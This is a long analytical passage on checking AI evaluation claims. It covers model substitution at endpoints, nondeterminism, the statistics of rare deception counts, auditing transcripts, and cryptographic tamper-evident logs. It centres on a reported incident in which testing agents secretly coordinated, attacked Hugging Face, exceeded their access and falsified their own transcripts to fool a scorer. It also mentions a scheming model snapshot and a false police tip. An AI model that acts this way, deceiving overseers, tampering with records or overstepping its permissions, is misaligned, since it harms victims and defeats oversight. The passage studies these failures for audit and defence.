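Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues avoided the last problem by using "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, an unchanged model keeps producing both tokens, while a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie and leaves only one. They sent five such prompts three times each day. If both tokens were equally likely, the chance that an unchanged model would give the same token all three times for every prompt would be about one in 1,000. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. The provider Together AI had announced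 one of these changes in its public changelog. It now sent requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. Anyone who repeated an old test of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 that week without reading the changelog would have tested the wrong model.

The version that evaluators test can also differ from the one the public gets. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. The tested version may instead be worse than the released one. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic then trained the model further before launch, so Apollo's result, though sound evidence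 about the snapshot, is weak evidence about the released model.

Border inputs might help show whether the released model is the one that was tested. An evaluator could record the model's replies to several of them before release and send the same prompts after launch. New serving hardware could also cause a mismatch, but the evaluator would then have a specific question to put to the developer.

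### Why the same request can get different answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found many exact ties between tokens, which should almost never occur. They attribute the ties to rounding and small variations in the calculation. The same effects explain why a model can answer the same question differently at temperature zero, even though the software always takes the most likely token at that setting.

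Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

The order depends partly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch and divides up its sums differently depending on the batch's size. An identical batch gives identical results, but users can't control how many other people send requests at the same moment, so the results look random to them. The type and number of chips also affect the order.

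Most of these differences are too small to change which token the model picks unless two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that point. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly this happens by running 350 requests alone and then again on a busy server. Typically the first few hundred tokens were identical, but after the first difference almost no tokens matched at the same position.

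Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. That figure is large partly because the test is small, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The length of the model's answers also varied by about 9,000 tokens. On a set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the two reasoning models varied by 1.0 and 1.6 points. The two models that answer without long reasoning varied by less than one point, probably because a short answer has fewer near-ties.

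Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit almost eliminated the variation, but it needs more memory and computing. Another remedy is batch-invariant computation, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers with standard software but only one with batch-invariant routines. Those routines increased the time for one task from 26 to 42 seconds, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the method, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the work on SGLang.

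The slowdown can be much greater on a shared server. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower routines, and output fell to 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates text at full speed, recalculates short stretches in a fixed way, and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. Only the requests that need repeatable answers are slowed down, which would suit a developer serving evaluators and ordinary customers on the same machines.

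Neither method makes results identical across different chips or software versions, and most services do not offer repeatable answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still listed production systems among the settings where outputs vary at temperature zero. A different answer on a second attempt is therefore not, by itself, a reason to suspect the developer of altering a record.

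### Three ways to repeat a result

People use "reproduce" for three different activities. An exact replay regenerates a particular run token by token. A statistical repetition reruns the same tasks with the same code and compares the rates. In an independent reproduction, another team tests the same claim with tasks, tools and grading code it built itself.

A successful exact replay is strong evidence that a transcript is authentic. If the coding assistant's weights, given the same inputs, produce the same false report of testing, the developer probably didn't invent it. But a replay doesn't show how often such reports occur. The evaluator also has to feed in the original tool results, because a web page or a package may have changed since. If the replay doesn't match exactly, an evaluator with the weights can use the scoring from *API-TAIL* to check whether the model would plausibly write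 the recorded tokens.

Statistical repetition suits a claim about a rate, such as 3 in 500, but it repeats any mistake in the shared code. Rerunning the HCAST tasks with the original scoring code would have reproduced the bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look worse than it was. An independent team would probably not have made the same error, but if its result differed, it would have to work out whether the model, the tasks or the grader caused the difference.

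For each activity, a report has to give different details about its settings.

| Setting | Exact replay | Statistical repetition | Independent reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact weights, serving software, chips, precision and batch size | Dated model version, provider and dates of the runs | The same, with any differences between the two teams' versions |
| Prompts | Every input token, including hidden instructions | System prompt and task templates | What each task asks and which instructions are essential |
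| Tools | Stored tool results, in order | Tool versions and starting files | What the tools let the model do |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, cut-offs, random seed | Temperature, cut-offs, reasoning effort | The same, with the reason for each choice |
| Token budget | Limit for that run | Limit, and how runs that hit it count | Limit, and whether a larger one changed the result |
| Number of attempts | Which attempt this was | Attempts per task, including failed and discarded ones | Attempts, and how the team combined them |
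| Scoring | Grader's model, instructions and settings, to replay the verdict | Grading code and threshold | A definition precise enough to build a new grader |

An evaluator can accurately report the same behaviour with very different headline figures, depending on the number of attempts at each task. If a model deceives in 0.6% of runs and the runs are independent, there is about a 5.8% chance that it will deceive at least once in ten attempts at a task.

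Much of the table matches the advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. The guide recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and scoring. It covers automated tests of ability but not agent tests or tests of how a model tends to behave, so it does not cover the coding example, which is both. The network plans to turn to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

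Outsiders usually have no control over sampling, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). Without that control, an outsider may be unable to fill in even the middle column, and should mark any missing settings as unknown.

The network's guide also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean that the provider is serving the model badly. This is sensible, but an evaluator who adjusts the set-up until the scores agree has not independently confirmed the developer's figure. Publishing the first result and every later adjustment would let readers judge how much of the agreement came from the adjustments.

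### What a count of three can support

Suppose an evaluator has repeated the coding test and wants to know what 3 deceptions in 500 runs imply about the model's true rate. The familiar textbook interval, 0.6% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −0.1% to 1.3%. A negative rate is impossible, and the formula is unreliable when events are rare. The Wilson interval works better. For an observed share p in n runs, its limits are

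(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.006 and n = 500, the limits are about 0.2% and 1.75%. The data are therefore compatible with a model that deceives users once in 500 runs and with one that does so almost nine times as often.

Even when an evaluator counts no deceptions, the model may still deceive at a low rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no deceptions in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 runs without a deception cannot rule out a rate just below 1% at 95% confidence. After a count of zero, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. To support a claim that a behaviour occurs less than once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a single case.

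Comparing two models takes even more runs. Suppose a developer says its new model deceives users 0.6% of the time, down from 1.2% for the old one. An evaluator would need roughly 3,900 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the evaluator ran each model only 500 times and found 3 deceptions by one and 9 by the other, that would be weak evidence of a difference, because two batches from the same model would split 12 deceptions at least that unevenly about one time in seven.

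All these figures assume that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 500 tasks are 50 basic problems with ten variants each. If a confusing test command in one problem leads the model to deceive on three of its variants, those deceptions are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, it is 3.7, so the 500 runs carry about as much information as 135 independent ones, and the interval for the same 0.6% widens to roughly 0.1% to 3.8%. Repeated attempts at a single task are correlated in the same way. With 500 runs, an evaluator usually learns more from 500 different tasks than from 50 tasks run ten times each, unless the aim is to learn about those 50.

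An interval around the count also does not correct for selection if the developer published only the best of its four batches.

### Withdrawn, unreleased and open models

When a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer run it. They can still regrade old transcripts and check the arithmetic, but they cannot try new tasks or test whether a rare behaviour was a fluke. Evaluators who may need to defend a finding should save complete logs while the model is available and run any extra repetitions before the announced retirement date. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That makes later tests possible, but Anthropic would decide who could run them.

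A model that was never released to the public is harder to check, because no outside records exist. Only the developer can rerun it, and the developer may refuse or have already replaced it.

Open weights remove most of these obstacles. Anyone who has downloaded the files can keep them after the developer stops offering the model, replay a transcript, recompute activations and run a test thousands of times without asking permission. Another team can do the same on its own machines and compare short digital fingerprints of the files to confirm that both used the same weights. This works only for a copy that the evaluator controls. The 11 mismatched Llama endpoints and most of the changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected involved open models on other companies' servers. Even on a private copy, a faulty template for formatting conversations or a bug in the serving software can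 change how the model behaves, so the evaluator's report should identify the template and software along with the weights.

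## Checking transcripts for gaps and alterations

Even when an evaluator knows which model ran, the transcripts may contain gaps or false entries. The most detailed outside check so far followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

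OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, the same day OpenAI released its own incident report.

### The investigation and its terms

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Their evidence was mainly a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

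The seven agreed questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company had investigated itself.

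OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, but the investigators had no mandate to check this. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so the investigators could not repeat that model's runs and had only the records.

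The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of these in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to the public version's first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

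METR had asked for more than this in a proposal it published just before the work began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside investigators to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It got the interviews and, by the third visit, nearly complete transcripts.

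What the investigators did with those records, and what they missed at first, suggests a procedure for checking any set of transcripts:

1. Ask how the developer assembled the set.
2. Reconcile its counts and timestamps.
3. Read a random sample for alterations.
4. Compare it with records that other organisations hold.
5. Test any AI reader against human labels.

### How the developer assembled the set

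On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. Its staff had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Searching this way is good for finding the worst behaviour but bad for estimating how many agents did something, and it misses any agent whose part in the attack didn't match the search terms.

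To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of these. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. Six out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 20% to 64%, so this check showed that a lot was missing but not how much. OpenAI repeated it with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, the company estimated that the set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

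For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the message board's address. There were 1,196 of these, some of which the investigators already had. An outsider can tell that this rule leaves out agents that never touched the main board. The investigators also tried to trace another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them, and for six more they identified the agent but not the action.

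| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | About 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The last figure is below 99% because many transcripts had gaps. The agents' virtual machines sometimes reset, which wiped the most recent part of the transcript, and some transcripts ended early for unknown reasons. The investigators used a separate method to estimate that resets had destroyed the records of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

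The missing transcripts affected the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was an agent name, and one agent with that name had given hundreds of assignments to the others. The investigators also didn't learn until that visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

To find missing transcripts, an evaluator has to sample from some other list, because the transcripts provided can't show which ones were left out. For the coding assistant, the evaluator could pick jobs at random from the company's computing records and ask for the transcript of each.

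The other list may also have gaps. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators found attempts by agents to delete or edit messages but no successful ones, and they thought it unlikely that the copy had changed much. Agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through that system. The investigators considered this figure plausible but did not check it carefully.

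### Counts and timestamps

Totals that should agree often don't, and it is worth asking why, even if the reason proves trivial. In the text of their report, Wijk and colleagues count 100 messages: 93 with a known action, six with a known agent and, by subtraction, one with neither. The table beside it splits the six into categories that add up to seven, so its rows total 101. The discrepancy doesn't affect their conclusion, but a similar one in a developer's count of 500 runs could come from a typing error or a missing batch.

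Timing is harder to fake consistently, but the transcripts gave only the approximate start and end times of each run. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the other times in the time available, so the investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a web server, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

The investigators tested this by hiding known times and predicting them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so the hidden ones usually had close neighbours. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Their readings of known times were right to within seconds, and their estimates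 to within minutes. This is good evidence that the method worked, though OpenAI, which supplied those 20 times, was the company under investigation.

An evaluator can use a timeline to look for sudden gaps in activity. The records of a large fraction of the agents end at almost the same moment, early on July 12, and the investigators never found out why. The agents may have stopped, or only the recording may have. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions by the attackers on July 11 and 3,892 on July 12. This drop of about half in the victim's own logs suggests that many agents did stop.

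### Transcripts that the agents altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, so that the transcript shows a different command or result from the real one. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned a different word. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but noted that a successful alteration might leave no trace. They also thought 7% was probably too low, because their search had missed some cases they knew about.

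The agents' written reasoning, if it is truthful, gives a motive. Many of their tasks were impossible. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. In the cases the investigators saw, agents wrote about fooling the scorer, not people. Some agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts. The investigators found no attempt that had succeeded by July 13, but they could not rule one out, and agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems after that date.

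A developer can hand over exactly what its systems stored and the record can still be false, although discussions of authenticity usually assume that the developer is the one with a reason to change it. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had, but the transcripts still contained the false entries.

An exact replay would not expose a false tool result in a transcript, because the model would write the same text whether the stored result was real or false. Signing the log afterwards would only preserve the false entry. Suppose a transcript from a coding assistant shows a test command followed by "all tests passed". To confirm that the test ran, the evaluator needs something outside the transcript, such as the files the test should have created or a log from the machine that ran it.

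Some parts of a transcript are more exposed to this kind of tampering than others. The model's own words, including its chain of thought, come straight from the model, while tool results come from a computer that the agent can use and, in this case, could interfere with. The agents did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, and in several cases the reasoning revealed the falsification because an agent wrote that its test had worked. An evaluator with only the tool calls would have had much less evidence.

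The other 93% still has value. Most of what the investigators reported is based on many transcripts and on messages that one agent wrote and others read, so a few false results would not overturn it. A claim that depends on a single tool result is much weaker.

### How many transcripts to read

The calculation for a count of zero deceptions also applies to altered transcripts. If 1% of the transcripts in a large set have been altered, an evaluator who reads 299 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one altered transcript. If 7% have been altered, reading 42 is enough for the same chance.

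Both numbers assume that the reader recognises every alteration on sight. If readers recognise only half of them, the numbers rise to 598 and 85. On their second visit, the investigators had 285 transcripts and had already scanned some of them for deception. A random set of that size with alterations in 7% would contain about 20 altered transcripts, though theirs was not random. They learned of the falsified tool calls only on the third visit, and found most of the 96 after they knew what to look for and ran a search designed for it.

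The sample also has to cover the whole period. The techniques spread from agent to agent after July 9, so a sample from July 8 would have shown no sign of them. Evaluators can guard against this by drawing some transcripts from each day and each batch of runs.

Sampling is a good way to detect a widespread problem in a set of transcripts, but a poor way to check a count of rare events. Suppose the coding assistant deceived users in 6 of its 500 runs, and three of those transcripts contain false test results that hide the deception. Altering only 0.6% of the transcripts would then halve the published count. An evaluator would have to read 316 of the 500 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three. If a single altered transcript would change the conclusion, they would have to read 475, so it makes more sense to read them all.

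### Records that other organisations hold

An agent that acts on someone else's computer leaves traces there that the developer doesn't control. Hugging Face, for example, independently detected an attack by such an agent. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) drew on a log of more than 17,000 events. At the time, the company did not know which model was behind them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. According to its incident report, OpenAI found the link on July 20 while investigating an alert about its own systems. It discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and an address belonging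 to OpenAI. Neither company could have established the link from its own records alone.

The two sets of records also agree on timing. Activity on the agents' message board peaked on July 11, as did the number of actions Hugging Face counted. OpenAI dated the last meaningful attack to July 13, and Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers that day. The transcripts fit both accounts, so there is outside support for the end of the investigation period, though not for its start.

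The agreement is a little weaker than it looks. HiddenLayer, a security company, notes that Hugging Face reconstructed its total of about 17,600 actions partly from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine. HiddenLayer instead studied the tools and stolen data that the agents had stored in public repositories on Hugging Face, which outsiders could examine without access to either company's internal logs.

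Outside records are better evidence of what happened than of why. Hugging Face's server logs, for example, could not have settled why the agents attacked. Both companies at first described the attack as an attempt to steal answers to the test. After reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. They also had an AI reader classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It gave this as the main motive for about 60 and the search for answers or other agents' transcripts for about 30.

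#### The activity in May

On September 16, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reported a claim by independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts and probed Hugging Face as early as May. *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face*, a Chinese account of the story by 李, adds that he found evidence that agents took over two accounts on May 13 and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers, in what looked like an attempt to map the network. There was no evidence that this led to a break-in. Two outside experts, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne and Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, found the attribution to OpenAI's agents convincing.

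OpenAI answered that it had already disclosed the events of May 13 and had told Hugging Face privately. Its incident report has an entry for that day, which describes an agent that needed a protein database file and used one exposed credential to look for it on Hugging Face. The entry does not mention a second account or malformed files. On this evidence, the report was accurate about May 13 but incomplete. Readers learned that only because someone outside OpenAI had looked at traces the company didn't hold.

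OpenAI's report includes much that is unflattering to the company. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it wasn't allowed. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym and another improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Even complete records don't protect against problems if the people who see them don't recognise what they mean.

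The report also gives readers little they can check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, observed that it contains no code and leaves out both the prompt OpenAI gave the agents and the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's post-mortem is a few pages shorter but includes lines of code and evidence from its systems.

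#### Other cases, and where outside records run out

Outsiders were also the first to uncover an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. 李 recounts that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their agents might be responsible only after Nightingale Collective had published its findings.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to a police website. Because the police received the tip, an evaluator could ask them for its text and time of arrival and compare these with Anthropic's transcript. A mismatch would mean that at least one of the records was wrong. The police could also say whether they had received other tips that Anthropic had not mentioned.

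None of this is available when an agent's actions stay inside the developer's systems. The coding assistant's 500 test runs, for example, used only the developer's computers. For runs like these, the best substitute is a second record that the agent cannot access, kept within the company by a different team from the one that publishes the results.

### Testing an AI reader

Many of the transcripts in the OpenAI investigation ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at an ordinary pace, so three people could not have read even one long transcript properly in six days alongside other work. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One investigator jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" (Basu, 2026, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace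 investigation*).

The investigators openly reported the mistakes. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified tool calls missed those made by the agent that had founded the message board. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten results, but only three to six were real.

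Some errors consistently made the agents look better than they were, so they do not average out over a thousand transcripts. The AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the first reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first had overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the submission.

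GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have caught it. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk. Hugging Face did so because commercial models refused to process its logs. Their safety filters could not tell a victim's records from an attacker's plans, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The investigators at OpenAI ran into similar filters until the company switched them off. An evaluator who reads records with the developer's model therefore needs the developer's help.

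The evaluator should measure how often the AI reader is wrong, whichever model is used. Checking the transcripts it flags shows how many flags are false. To estimate how many problems it misses, people also have to check a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag, without knowing what it concluded about them.

Suppose an AI flags 96 of 1,300 transcripts as altered, and people confirm every one. They then check 100 of the remaining 1,204 and find two more that were altered. The best estimate is that the AI missed about 24 altered transcripts and caught 80%. But with a sample of only 100, it could plausibly have missed anywhere from 7 to 84, so it may have caught as many as 93% or as few as 53%. If a report gives only the 96 confirmed alterations, evaluators can't estimate how many the AI missed.

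When transcripts are too long for people to read in full, they can label short excerpts instead, although some alterations can be recognised only in a wider context. Evaluators can also plant alterations in copies of genuine transcripts and count how many the AI reader finds. This takes little effort, and the evaluators know the right answers. However, the test probably overestimates how well the AI reader detects real alterations, because evaluators can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

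Labellers also need a clear definition of what to count. The investigators' final search found that at least 20% of agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches gave about 50%, because their looser criteria included some other ways of cheating the scorer. Neither figure is an error, but someone who saw only the first would get a very different idea of the incident from someone who saw only the second.

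### Whether the terms precluded independence

Critics argued that an investigation on these terms could not be independent, because OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records, approved the quotations and could remove whatever it wanted. They objected most strongly to the dates. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and OpenAI itself reported that the agents in the July attack had trained during that period. The investigators therefore could not see the records most likely to explain how the behaviour began. The critics thought they should have demanded those records and, if OpenAI refused, publicly withdrawn. The investigators had some leverage, because OpenAI had already announced that they were coming.

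The investigators' answer is partly that they never claimed to explain the causes. In their report, they list what they did not examine, including how training produced the behaviour, and warn readers that they neither saw OpenAI's report in advance nor checked its claims. They also wrote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators in. They acknowledged that this pressure had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but said they stood by their substantive claims. Forlini reported that METR publicly thanked OpenAI and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

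The critics are right about the scope. An outside team that cannot trace evidence back past a date the company chose does not control its own investigation, and the finding about May shows that there was earlier evidence to trace. Their criticism of the findings is less persuasive. The investigators discovered that their first set of transcripts was mostly incomplete, told OpenAI they would say so in print, and got a set four times as large. They would have had little reason to do that if their only purpose were to protect the company.

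However, the evaluators had no right to the larger dataset. On August 3 they asked for broader data and offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI at first chose to proceed without providing it, and reversed that decision only after the second draft. Otherwise, the public report would have been based on about 30% of the activity and would not have mentioned falsified tool calls. A written agreement could give evaluators the right to extend the date range and the data when the records show a need to look further, and to publish any refusal. That would address much of the critics' objection while keeping the access that made the findings possible.

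## Making records tamper-evident

The investigators at OpenAI had the company's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts. Cryptography and secure hardware can give an evaluator stronger evidence by making a record tamper-evident, which means that people can still alter it but others can detect the change. The right method depends on who might alter the record, because an agent, an engineer and the company as a whole can access it at different stages.

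*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) sorts evidence into four grades by the tampering each would expose.

| Grade | Evidence | The agent edits it | The company rewrites it later | The company invents it before sealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| 1 | Logs that the provider keeps | Exposed | Hidden | Hidden |
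| 2 | Signed logs, with a summary held by an outside witness | Exposed | Exposed | Hidden |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware, or with a proof of the computation | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

Someone who breaks the secure hardware itself can tamper undetected at every grade.

A conclusion gets the same grade as the weakest record it depends on. Suppose the developer of the coding assistant signs all 500 transcripts and gives an outsider a summary of them, which makes the transcripts grade 2. If the only evidence that a test ran is the assistant's final message, the conclusion that it ran is still grade 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same rule to the whole audit, which gets the lowest of three grades: one for the records, one for who controls the auditor, and one for how many components the auditor's AI tools share with the system being audited.

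Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the detection rates in their paper from a theoretical model rather than measuring them. For an internal audit that uses the company's own logs and an agent from the same model family, they calculated a 5.9% chance of catching and reporting each of two kinds of fault, and no chance for two other kinds. The 5.9% is the product of a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds and a 9.9% chance that the second agent catches what the first one missed. They assumed the first number and derived the second from another assumption. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zeros follow from their rule that ordinary logs cannot expose those two kinds of fault. The paper's grades are useful for working out who could have changed a record, but its percentages do not measure the performance of a real audit.

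### If the agent can reach the record

A provider's log qualifies for Grade 1 only if the agent cannot change it. Storage by the company is not enough, because the agents at OpenAI falsified tool calls in transcripts that the company stored. The recording software has to run where the agent cannot interfere with it.

The machine that runs a tool can sign each result before the agent receives it. If the agent then changes "2 tests failed" to "all tests passed", the signature no longer matches. This protection fails if the agent gains control of that machine and its signing key, so the key should be on a system that the agent cannot use.

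### If the company could rewrite it later

Grade 2 uses hashes, signatures and an outside witness. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, usually 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

A developer can publish the hash of a transcript today and the transcript itself a year later, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the two match. Cryptographers call this a hash commitment. If a record is short, an outsider might discover its text early by testing guesses against the hash. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random string, called a salt, to the record before hashing it, then publish the salt with the record.

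A digital signature identifies who made the commitment. The developer computes it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. But the developer could still sign two versions of a log and show each to a different audience, or sign a new version next month and backdate it. So the hash also has to go to a witness, such as a regulator or a public register, that records when it arrived.

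#### One hash for 1,300 transcripts

The developer could join all its transcripts into one file and publish a single hash. To check one transcript, though, an evaluator would then need all the others, and some may be confidential. A Merkle tree avoids this. For 1,300 transcripts, about as many as the investigators at OpenAI eventually received, the developer would build it as follows:

1. Hash each transcript, which gives 1,300 hashes.
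2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves 650.
3. Repeat, moving the last hash up unchanged whenever the number is odd. The count falls to 325, 163, 82, 41, 21, 11, 6, 3, 2 and finally 1.
4. Publish that last hash, called the root, with the number of transcripts, and send both to the witness.

Suppose an evaluator later receives transcript 700 and wants to check that it was in the set. The developer also supplies the hash of transcript 699, its partner in the first round, and the partner hash from each later round, 11 hashes or 352 bytes in all. The evaluator hashes transcript 700, joins the result to the first partner hash, hashes the pair, and continues up the tree. If the hash of the eleventh pair equals the published root, the transcript is exactly the one the developer committed to, and the evaluator has confirmed this without seeing any other transcript. Even for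 a set of a million transcripts, the proof would need only 20 hashes.

The published count also lets investigators detect missing transcripts. If OpenAI had sent a witness a root and a count every night, the investigators could have asked for the missing ones by number.

A log that grows each day needs one more check, because a new root could hide changes to old entries. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest using the method from certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. With each new root, the log's operator supplies a few hashes that prove the new tree contains the old one unchanged.

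All of this protects a record only once the developer has committed to it. If the developer deletes three embarrassing transcripts before building the tree, the root covers the remaining 1,297 and every check succeeds. The developer could also replace them with invented ones. Committing to each run within minutes leaves less time for tampering, but a developer determined to cheat could still do it.

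### If the company could invent it from the start

To expose an invented record, an evaluator needs evidence about the computation that supposedly produced it. That evidence can come from secure hardware, from repeating the computation, or from a mathematical proof.

#### Running the test inside secure hardware

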